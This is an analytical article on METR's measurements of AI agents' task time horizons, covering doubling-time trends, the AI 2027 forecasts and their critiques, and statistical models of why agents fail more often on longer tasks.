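| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |

The horizon grew nearly 1,500-fold from the first row to the last, or about ten and a half doublings in six years. Those two rows alone give a doubling time of about 209 days. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all the frontier models' horizons and got 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks for the newer models and again got a doubling time of about seven months.

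The confidence interval comes from recalculating the trend 10,000 times, each time on a new random sample of task families, tasks and runs from the data. The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend, and can typically be off by a factor of two in either direction. Tasks that take people equally long can vary a lot in difficulty for AI, and if the sample happens to contain easy ones, every model looks better than it should. Errors of this kind move the whole trend line up or down but barely change its slope.

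A consistent error in the human times at one end of the scale would distort the slope, though random errors matter little because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Most of the longer tasks never had a successful timed attempt, so their times are estimates. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

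Kwa and colleagues also examined how newer models had improved, by sorting 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1 according to what had gone wrong. GPT-4 had failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. This fits Aschenbrenner's argument that models needed to learn to correct their mistakes before they could do long work. But o1 gave up too early or submitted an unchecked answer in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 of GPT-4's, possibly because o1's failures came on harder tasks.

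### METR's extrapolation

In its announcement, METR predicts that if the trend continues, in less than five years (before the spring of 2030) agents will do, without help, much of the software work that now takes people days or weeks. It estimates that agents will be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years.

A 40-hour week is about 41 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a gap of 5.3 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a week in 3.1 years, in the spring of 2028. The 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes, so it needs 7.3 doublings and would reach a week in the middle of 2029. The later date applies if a forecast of week-long work means that agents will usually succeed at it.

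For the longer forecast, METR used Ngo's milestone of a month of work, or 167 hours. It also reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works, as a person does. The paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon is late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

Errors in the measured horizon shift these dates much less than errors in the doubling time. If every horizon is really a tenth of what METR measured, reaching a month takes only 3.3 more doublings, or a little under two years. METR projected that going from o1's 39 minutes to a month would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that projection, while doubling the time each doubling takes would add 4.8 years.

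The 80% interval covers only noise in the past data. It leaves out the authors' two main worries, whether the test tasks resemble real work and whether the trend would change. The forecast also extrapolates to month-long tasks, which are more than five times as long as the longest task METR tested.

Progress already seemed to be speeding up, with the horizon doubling every 104 days among 2024 models. If the 2024–2025 trend continued, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would move about two and a half years earlier, to around 2027. METR had less confidence in this faster trend because it rested on only six models. The paper suggests that developers had begun to train models specifically to act as agents, which could keep speeding up progress or be a one-time gain. Limits on computing power could slow progress, and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up.

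### Messier work, and METR's own code

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because a program has to score them. Nothing changes while the agent is thinking, nobody else is involved, and a mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make work "messy", including limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone, unclear scoring and the need to coordinate in real time. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every property it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

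Agents did worse on messier tasks, with each extra point of messiness lowering the success rate by roughly 8% compared with what a task's length would predict. But they improved just as quickly on these tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and tidier halves. This suggests that METR's figures are too high for messy work, but that the horizon for such work is growing too. The evidence only covers tasks with messiness scores up to 8, though, and many of the jobs that the forecasters had in mind are messier than that.

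Making a task messier can also slow people down but help an agent. In one task, people and agents had to answer a question about "the AR report" from a collection of documents. METR made a second version with meaningless file and folder names and a vaguer prompt. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without those words in the prompt, it searched more broadly.

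The method gave a faster trend on SWE-bench Verified, with a doubling time of about 70 days. METR attributes this to the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already has a few hours' experience with the code. METR had contractors try four of the issues labeled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take much longer than labeled, then the early models, which could do only those tasks, were better than they seemed, and progress since then has been slower than the trend suggests. Errors in the human time estimates can therefore distort the doubling time even when the trend looks smooth.

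In its smallest check, METR gave three models five real issues from one of its own code repositories, splitting one of the issues in two. It also compared how long its contractors and the people who maintained the code took to fix them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One error took a maintainer five minutes to fix and a contractor 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes before METR could use it.

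The models did as well as expected from their horizons if METR used the contractors' times, but worse than expected if it used the maintainers' times. The easiest issue for a maintainer, adding simple comments to ten files, took less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in all of about 30 runs. The contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but seemed to lose track of the larger codebase.

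Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes might therefore equal only three to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. If the same ratio held for long projects, agents would match a maintainer's week of work about 1.3 to 2.4 years after matching a contractor's. The ratio probably shrinks on longer projects, because learning the code takes a smaller share of the time, but METR compared the two groups on only four issues, each of which took the maintainers 20 minutes or less.

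### Reading the number

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon measures task length, not running time, and doesn't apply to work in general. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 under a new title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which is more accurate because no task required a mouse or a conversation and horizons in other fields can be far shorter. Even within software, human effort does not always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and how often a model succeeded. The price ought to reflect the hours involved, and METR's author wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why it failed to.

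An agent with a one-hour horizon can't safely be given every task shorter than an hour. With a b of 1, it fails one 15-minute task in five. The formula also gives this agent a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but METR refuses to report such figures. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could succeed on only 98% of them, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

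## Forecasts drawn from the trend in 2025 and how that year turned out

To predict a date from METR's trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough and how fast the horizon will keep growing. The best-known attempt of 2025 was AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. AI agents take over coding at a fictional company, OpenBrain, in early 2027, and then the rest of its research. By the end of that year, OpenBrain has an AI far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other, the company slows down to make its AI safer and people survive.

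The scenario's 2027 date was older than METR's trend. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 when the group began writing in early 2024. Moving the story by a year or two would have meant rewriting much of it. The numerical forecast came later and mainly explained the group's reasoning.

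*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave 2027 as one of the most likely years for the first big step, the automation of coding. All the forecasters' medians were later, because each of them gave some probability to much later dates. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own numbers into the model and arrived at 2033. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, they included about a year for disruptions outside the model, such as government intervention or setbacks at AI companies.

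### From a horizon to a date

The simplest forecast can be calculated without a model. METR's milestone of a 167-hour month is 7.4 doublings above the one-hour horizon of March 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it had since 2019, it reaches the milestone in 52 months, in mid-2029. If it doubles every four months, close to the pace of 2024, it reaches the milestone in 30 months, in the late summer of 2027.

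Lifland and Jurkovic chose a harder target, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, in a thirtieth of the time, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The definition doesn't require it to decide which experiments are worth running.

Lifland guessed that such an AI would have to succeed four times in five at real projects that take people six months. Because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and its contractors were neither top experts nor familiar with the code, Lifland raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set the requirement at a month and a half. He reasoned that METR's contractors had scored a horizon of only 90 minutes, so AI might overtake people at much of the work long before its horizon reached ten years.

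They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent figures. If a working month is 160 hours and a working year is 2,000, Jurkovic's threshold is 9.9 doublings away and Lifland's is 16.3. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028 and Lifland's in April 2031. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released. It also assumes that progress speeds up along the way because AI helps with AI research.

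Lifland put more weight on a second method, which breaks the difference between tests and real work into separate gaps. It starts when agents match the best people on RE-Bench and estimates how long they will then take to manage tidy projects of about a month. To that it adds Lifland's best guesses for the remaining gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate: three for coping with very large codebases, six for working from a vague description without tests, about three for juggling several projects and learning the company's specialised work, seven for speed and cost, and five and a half for anything overlooked. These add up to 24.5 months. FutureSearch's guesses for the same gaps add up to 62, including 18 for vague descriptions alone.

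Nobody could check these guesses in 2025, because the AI they describe didn't exist. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so new gaps keep appearing once AI has closed the old ones. The reply there was that the warning is fair, since people once thought chess would require general intelligence, but that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal.

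### If each doubling takes less time than the last

The most contested part of the model is its superexponential branch, to which Lifland gave a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%. In this branch, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. If T is the first doubling time and d is the fraction by which each doubling shrinks, then n doublings take

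T + T(1 − d) + T(1 − d)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T/d. With T at 4.5 months and d at 10%, the limit is 45 months. A forecast that starts in March 2025 therefore has the horizon becoming infinite in December 2028.

The table gives the dates for several values of d. It starts from 15 minutes in March 2025, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

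| Each doubling shorter by | 1.5-month horizon (Jurkovic) | 10-year horizon (Lifland) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | December 2028 | April 2031 | never |
| 5% | March 2028 | June 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10% | August 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 15% | March 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 |
| 20% | November 2026 | January 2027 | February 2027 |

Lifland's threshold is 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. If the doubling time stays constant, Lifland's takes more than two years longer to reach. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (d = 10%), it takes eight months longer, and at 20% only two months longer. So if doubling times shrink, the forecast date depends mostly on d and very little on which threshold is used. Raising d from 5% to 15% brings the ten-year horizon forward by nearly two years.

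Some data supported Lifland and Jurkovic, since METR's doubling time had been about half as long in 2024 as over the whole period. But they argued mainly from the skills that longer tasks require. On AXRP, Lifland said that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills, while an agent capable of a 100-year project would need few more for a 500-year project, because it must already know how to plan, notice mistakes and change course. He also argued that an AI better than people at everything would eventually succeed at tasks of any length, giving it an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never produce.

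METR's definition weakens the second argument because it is based on whether an agent succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. An AI could outperform everyone on very long projects but still fail at most of them, so its horizon would be finite. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded this in a footnote, but added that extremely long horizons would still lend some support to superexponential growth.

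The skills argument indicates a direction for d but not a value. Lifland said he set d by writing down how much harder he thought some jumps in task length were than others, without looking at the dates this would imply, and then choosing the value that best matched those judgments. He also gave a little weight to fitting past data. In the original model, he split his probability evenly between exponential and superexponential growth, partly because so many people disagreed with him. By 2026 he put 90% on superexponential growth, though with a wide spread of values for d, some too small to make much practical difference.

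### The critics

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) points out that the limit T/d depends on neither the starting horizon nor the target. Even if an AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the superexponential branch would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the whole model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

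Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the argument about skills applies mainly to long tasks. That is a reasonable defence of the idea, but the original code did not link the two, and he added the link in an update. He also gave d a range of values. The first version had fixed it at 10% in every superexponential run, although few other numbers matter as much.

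Even the model's "exponential" branch grew faster than exponentially, because the model assumed that AI would help with research. When titotal applied that assumption to past years, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the boost from AI tools was 3 to 30%.

Another of titotal's objections, that very different curves can fit the same data, would apply to any forecast of this kind. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points on METR's chart, and both fit closely. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months in that year. titotal then drew six curves, giving a plausible reason for ignoring the points each one missed. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to about ten years away,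 or never.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth. It had argued that the trend was steeper than it looked because companies now released models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that earlier releases would make the true trend shallower. Even so, the group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the mistakes do not make the model a bad one. The group would also have liked more data, but thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgement than to leave it out.

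Their own corrections undermined the 2027 date more than that reply suggests. Lifland's May 2025 update, which followed suggestions from another reader, moved the median of the simple horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029 and that of the second method from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI research. In one example it multiplied the pace of progress by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The bug had moved the second method's median by about nine months. Since the model's central date shifted by a year and a half within a month, its results show that 2027 was possible but are only weak evidence for 2027 over 2029.

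More data did not settle the shape of the curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with models up to GPT-5.2 and finds that four shapes fit them equally well. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, which is exponential growth, the horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. If the line bends upward as a quadratic, the range is July 2028 to March 2032. (Both are 95% intervals.)

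In the LessWrong discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a commenter from METR's side objected that the analysis made too little use of the oldest models. Judging by the data back to GPT-2, the best fits were probably the straight line and a curve that bends up slightly. This counts against the steepest forecasts, but even a slight bend can move the forecast date considerably. In the table above, the dates for no shrinkage and 5% shrinkage are 22 months apart at Lifland's threshold.

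### Forecasts without a model

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Anthropic went further in March, writing in its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei's essay had given 2026 only as the earliest date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research said it knew of no other AI company with an official date and was sceptical of Anthropic's.

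Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, thought the industry was promising too much. In an October 2025 interview, he spoke of a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them. When the interviewer asked what would take ten years, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025).

Altman's forecast is hard to score because "join the workforce" has no threshold. At least in programming, companies were paying substantial sums for agents. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. That revenue shows that customers wanted the product, but not that their output had changed. Karpathy's forecast will take until the 2030s to test. It doesn't conflict with a rising time horizon, because an agent can succeed at half of METR's tidy five-hour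 tasks and still be too unreliable to employ.

### The horizons of 2025

METR measured the year's leading models as they came out.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The time horizon doubled 2.3 times in the nine months from the first row to the last, or once every 119 days. This matches the four-month doubling time in the simple calculation, which gives a one-month horizon in the summer of 2027.

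The last figure was also the least certain. The bottom of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes, and METR's January 2026 note says its author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The year's doubling time would be 149 days at 3.5 hours, 100 days at 6.5 hours, and 308 days at the bottom of the interval, which would mean slower growth than the long-run trend.

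METR had too few tasks that take one to four hours, the range in which most of the progress in 2025 took place. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A defender of the chart replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other data, not on those few tasks. That answers the doubt about the long-run trend, but any estimate of whether the trend sped up in 2025 still depends heavily on those 14 tasks.

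In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research updated his forecasts in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but it had not. He reported a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The data were also consistent with a single jump when o3 came out, followed by growth at nearly the old rate. He expected the horizon to double every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028.

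Greenblatt doubted that shortening doubling times would matter much before agents could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, because an exponential curve still fitted well after many doublings. He also thought that the skills people use for projects of a few months would carry over to projects of a few years, but that the skills they use for a day or a week of work would not. He put the chance of strong superexponential growth before that point at 10 to 15%, while Kokotajlo put it at about 35%. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His estimate for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because a year of progress at or above the trend also made a plateau less likely.

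Claude Opus 4.5 appeared 109 days after GPT-5 with slightly more than twice its horizon, so the first doubling after his forecast came much sooner than he had predicted. However, METR's intervals are so wide that one such step proves little. Redwood Research later changed its view on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth on these tasks is already well into the superexponential range, because an agent that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. On many other tasks, poor judgement and unnoticed errors still stop agents.

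### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each quantity, they calculated a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

AI 2027's largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose respondents also overestimated progress on the benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. AI 2027 did better on revenue, predicting $18 billion a year for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion.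 The scenario also had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

Computing power grew roughly on schedule, though probably no company had trained a model with substantially more of it than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. AI's speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had decided that their figure for the start of 2025 was too high. Most of the qualitative predictions held up. Coding agents began to change programmers' work, and computer-using agents, which are advertised in the story as personal assistants, struggled to find users.

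How well AI 2027 predicted time horizons depends on which curve is treated as its forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 forecasting model in which the scenario's dates come true, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the AI 2027 website. titotal had complained that the website graph's caption described each doubling as 15% shorter than the last, while the model used 10%, and that no version of the model had produced the curve. The AI 2027 team had shared the graph widely as a rough illustration, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now acknowledged that it contained an error.

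The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Aggregates by category ranged from 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which the authors considered a worse guide. In July 2026 they added a note that the pace was nearer 75% based on newer data, and the fuller regrading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 90%. That regrading leaves out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly, so the rise from 65% doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

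At 65% of the story's pace, its year of runaway progress would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their forecasts had already moved later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work went from 2028 in April to 2030 in November, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Several newspapers reported this as the collapse of a firm prediction for 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

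By mid-2026 the group had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. It still could not say what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would, and the disagreement over superexponential growth changed its forecasts by years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This speed-up is harder to measure than a horizon, and the main evidence for it includes surveys of Anthropic's own staff, but the group thought it had a better idea of how large the speed-up would have to be than of how long the horizon would.

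## Why agents fail more often on longer tasks

The 2025 forecasts extrapolated the task length at which agents succeed half the time, but someone who hands over a week of work usually needs a higher success rate than that. Estimating the task length that agents can complete reliably requires knowing how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and why. METR's curve describes the fall but doesn't explain it. It isn't obvious why an agent that can do eight hours of work can't do 16, since a 16-hour task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row.

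### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord of Oxford University offered the simplest possible explanation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need and not the agent's own. The hazard rate is the chance of such a mistake in the next minute, given that none has happened yet. Radioactive atoms also have a constant hazard rate, which is why a half-life is enough to describe them. If agents are similar, the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and its chance of success on a task of length t is

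S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon then has a 1.15% chance of ruining the task in any given minute. It completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the success rate. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is too low for a two-day horizon.

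One would expect a constant hazard if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. A constant hazard would also suggest that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

Solving the formula for t gives the task length at any success rate:

t = h × log₂(1/S)

Under this rule, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, since log₂(1.25) is 0.322. For 90% success the fraction is 0.152, and for 99% it is about 1/69. Each additional nine, as in 99.9%, divides the length by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes from METR's original 50% horizon and 18 minutes from the corrected one. METR's own 80% figures were 15 minutes originally and 20 minutes after the correction.

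To do week-long work reliably, an agent needs a 50% horizon much longer than a week. An 80% success rate on 40-hour tasks requires a 50% horizon of 124 hours, or about three working weeks. A 99% success rate requires 2,759 hours, or nearly a year and a half of work. On METR's seven-month trend, agents will succeed at week-long tasks half the time by spring 2028, but reaching 99% will take another 6.1 doublings, until autumn 2031. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, as it did in 2025, the extra wait is two years.

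Ord claimed only that a constant hazard was a good starting assumption. His curve fitted the AI agents' results roughly as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two, but it fitted human results noticeably worse. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate on 12-hour tasks would be 0.4% (Ord's paper says 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours), but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, or that the data may simply have pooled people of different ability.

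### Hazard rates that seem to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard stays constant during a task if k is 1, as in Ord's half-life model, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The value for people was lower, at about 0.37. Hamilton took this gap to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while agents keep making random errors throughout. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear trend with ability.

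The value of k matters a lot away from the 50% point. The table compares three agents (or people) that all have a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Hamilton's result changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also reported that he had been "quite sure" Claude Opus 4.5's k would be close to the human value, because the model had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. Its k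 turned out to be much like that of other agents, and he could not say why.

For a given 50% horizon h, a lower k means that an agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than h and less often on shorter ones. With a k of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about h/1,160, compared with h/69 when k is 1. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about three seconds or less, and an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 23 working years to complete week-long tasks 99% of the time.

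That number is too uncertain to plan around, though. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one and found that each fitted better for seven models. The curves are nearly identical in the middle, where most of the data lie, but diverge away from it. Ord estimates that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Hamilton estimated that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has about 230. METR's payment scheme also makes the human value of k doubtful, because people who quit early look statistically the same as people whose risk of failure falls with time.

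### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the same curve

Both fits compare short tasks with long ones. Neither follows an agent through a task, so they are poor evidence for any claim about what happens during one.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Within each task, the hazard is constant. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 84% of the time if they are easy and 6% if they are hard, which averages 45%. If all tasks shared the same constant hazard, success would drop to 20% at two hours and 4% at four, but the actual averages are 36% and 25%. Success falls more slowly because the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half. This makes the agent appear to become more dependable as it works, even though its hazard within each task stays the same.

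Ord anticipated this in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved it. If METR's curve for an agent has a slope b of 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards reproduces it exactly, and so does some mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the Weibull fit still gave a k of 0.53, close to the values that had convinced Ord. Better measurement of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

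Zhao's result doesn't show that hazards are constant or rising. It removes the evidence that they fall.

### Running the same task twice

METR's repeated runs of each agent on each task can help show whether the hazard, the risk of a fatal mistake per minute, changes during a task. The ordinary curve of success against task length leaves this information out. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task of the same difficulty once, because both involve 120 minutes at the same risk. This holds at every level of difficulty, so the comparison still works on a mix of easy and hard tasks. A curve showing the chance of two successes in a row should therefore lie exactly one doubling of task length to the left of the ordinary curve. The gap is smaller if the hazard rises during a task, because a two-hour task is then riskier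 than two one-hour tasks, and larger if the hazard falls.

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard in any version of the analysis. For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the typical gap was about half a doubling or less, which points to a rising hazard. Runs that METR launched together might agree only because they share a fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The gap was still reliably below one doubling for all five of the strongest models in the older release and for three of the five testable ones in the newer. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao cites, independently reached a similar conclusion.

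The result is less reliable than those counts suggest. It disappeared for all ten of the strongest models in the newer release when Zhao excluded tasks whose length METR had estimated, leaving only those with timed people completing them.

An agent's runs of the same task clearly tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and success depended only on task length, an agent's runs of a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, this happens in 83% of cases.

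This means that requiring consistent success shortens the horizon less than it otherwise would. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose figures Zhao reports, measured the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row, and found it 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With independent runs and a b of 1, it would have been 5.3 times shorter. So an agent that has done a task once will probably do it again, which is useful to anyone who needs the same job done every day. This is less useful for a new job, because the owner doesn't know in advance which group the job belongs to. Four successes in a row is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because an agent that fails one attempt in six still has nearly an even chance of meeting it.

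### Running the same task at two lengths

The repeated-run test still assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this because each of its tasks has only one length, so Zhao built tasks that each come in two lengths.

The tasks are chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another, and every result is a single digit. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of the 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 72% when another 24 steps followed. Later experiments on fresh chains found gaps of 10 to 14 percentage points for the same model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is stronger, so it was tested on 48 and 96 steps instead,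 and its gap was 32 points.

Most of Qwen3-8B's drop in score came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. Lengthening the lists while still asking for just 24 results lowered its score by about 12 points. Asking for all 48 results lowered it by roughly one more point, too little to distinguish from chance. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop.

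So a long task can be harder from the beginning, before the agent has made any mistakes. If METR's longer tasks also start with more files to read and more instructions to track, agents could fail at them more often than a constant hazard predicts without becoming more error-prone as they work. Zhao tested two fairly weak models on tasks without tools, so the results show that this can happen, but not that it explains METR's results. On at least some chains, errors also built up faster in the second half of the longer version. But when Qwen3-8B received the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting a long task into pieces can therefore help a lot, if someone or something can check each intermediate result.

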